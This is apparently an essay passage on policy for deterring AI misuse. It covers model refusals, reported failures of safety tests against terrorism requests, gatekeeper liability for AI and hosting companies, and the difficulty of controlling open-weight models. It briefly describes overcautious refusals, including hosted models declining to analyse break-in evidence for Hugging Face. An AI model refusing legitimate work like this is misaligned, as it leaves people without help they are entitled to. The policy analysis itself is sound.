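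Developers of hosted models practise denial by training models to refuse dangerous requests, blocking such requests with filters or banning accounts. Recent tests found large gaps in these measures. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported on 18 November 2026 that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet.

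Terrorist groups also use AI outside such tests. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich in interviews in 2025 and 2026 that the group had begun using AI years earlier.

Some of the gaps may come from what governments choose to test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the main AI companies to test models before release, but they cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so bombings and shootings would fall outside them. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's terrorism research centre, found no apparent plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general.

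Imperfect refusals are still useful, because a person with little skill may give up after three of them, while a determined group will keep trying or use a different model. Refusals by hosted models therefore probably work best against impulsive and unskilled offenders, who are also the easiest to trace.

Potential victims can protect themselves whichever model an offender uses. Many websites now use protection services that filter out the most common kinds of booter traffic, and these work equally well whether or not the booter's customer is anonymous. Repairing a security flaw also prevents attacks through it, whether by a hosted model, an open-weight model or a person working alone.

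### Making identifiable companies responsible

Governments could also require companies to deny help to offenders, and punish those that don't. A company has a registered address, bank accounts and staff, so L and R are close to 100 per cent. If a regulator notices half of all breaches, a $2 million fine has an expected cost of $1 million. To impose the same expected cost on an anonymous offender with a 1 per cent chance of punishment, a court would need to set a fine of $100 million, which almost nobody could pay.

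Lawyers call this approach gatekeeper liability. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman wrote that it makes sense only if the misconduct is serious and ordinary penalties fail to deter it. The gatekeepers must also lack enough reason of their own to prevent the misconduct, but be able to prevent it reliably even when offenders could look for another supplier. Finally, the law must be able to make them do so at reasonable cost.

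Serious misuse of AI by people whom police can't trace meets the first of these conditions. The second is debatable, since AI companies already lose reputation and customers when criminals use their models. The other two depend on the kind of company.

| Company | What it could do | How an offender could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts | Use an open-weight model or a less careful provider |
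| Developer of an open-weight model | Test it and remove dangerous abilities before release | Retrain the model, or use an older one |
| Hosting company | Check customers, shut down servers after complaints | Use a company in another country, or a home computer |
| Seller of computing | Check large buyers | Buy or rent a small amount |

Booter cases show that the companies these sites rely on can make a difference. In 2017, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and their revenue fell significantly, though they then switched to cryptocurrency. US hosting companies and sellers of web addresses helped the FBI take over booter sites in 2022. In 2024, the British police asked Google at least 25 times to remove booters from its search results, where they have now almost disappeared.

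The law already punishes companies and individuals who knowingly help criminals. Prosecutors charged IPStresser's alleged operator with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. A duty to prevent misuse would go further by covering companies that did not intend any harm. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, moves partly in this direction. It treats software as a product, and a company can remain liable for a defect even if someone else contributed to the damage. Victims would still have to show that a model was defective, and courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because it helped a criminal. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption would cover some open-weight models.

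Many people object to making companies pay for crimes their customers commit. Criminals choose to commit their crimes, and a language model, like a library or a car, has far more innocent users than guilty ones. The objection is weaker when a company knew about the risk and could have prevented a serious harm cheaply. A company's failure to act on repeated reports about an account would be much harder to excuse than its model's ordinary answer to a chemistry question. Much would therefore depend on how precisely a law described the company's duty.

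Liability could also make companies too cautious. A company that is liable for harmful answers but not for unhelpful refusals has a reason to refuse any doubtful request. Hugging Face ran into such refusals in July, when hosted models would not analyse evidence of a break-in at the company. Companies might also collect more records about everyone to defend themselves in court, which would reduce privacy.

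A duty on developers of open models is useful only before release, because a developer who discovers a danger later can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the old one. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that nobody has solved how to prove that someone has deleted a copy. It concludes that governments can restrain the training of dangerous models much more easily than their use.

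Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that a major AI-enabled attack could bring heavy-handed regulation, including mandatory data collection and limits on distributing models, which could stunt US development and benefit China. The article gives this as a reason for AI companies to act first, by hiring terrorism experts and taking conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

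The competition argument has some force for open-weight models, because an offender can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. US duties might then burden US developers without denying offenders much. The duties would still work against people who use whatever model is easiest to get, and the booter studies suggest that there are many of them. Against a determined group that can run its own model, it may be more useful to place duties on companies outside AI, such as those that sell dangerous materials or run the systems the group wants to attack.
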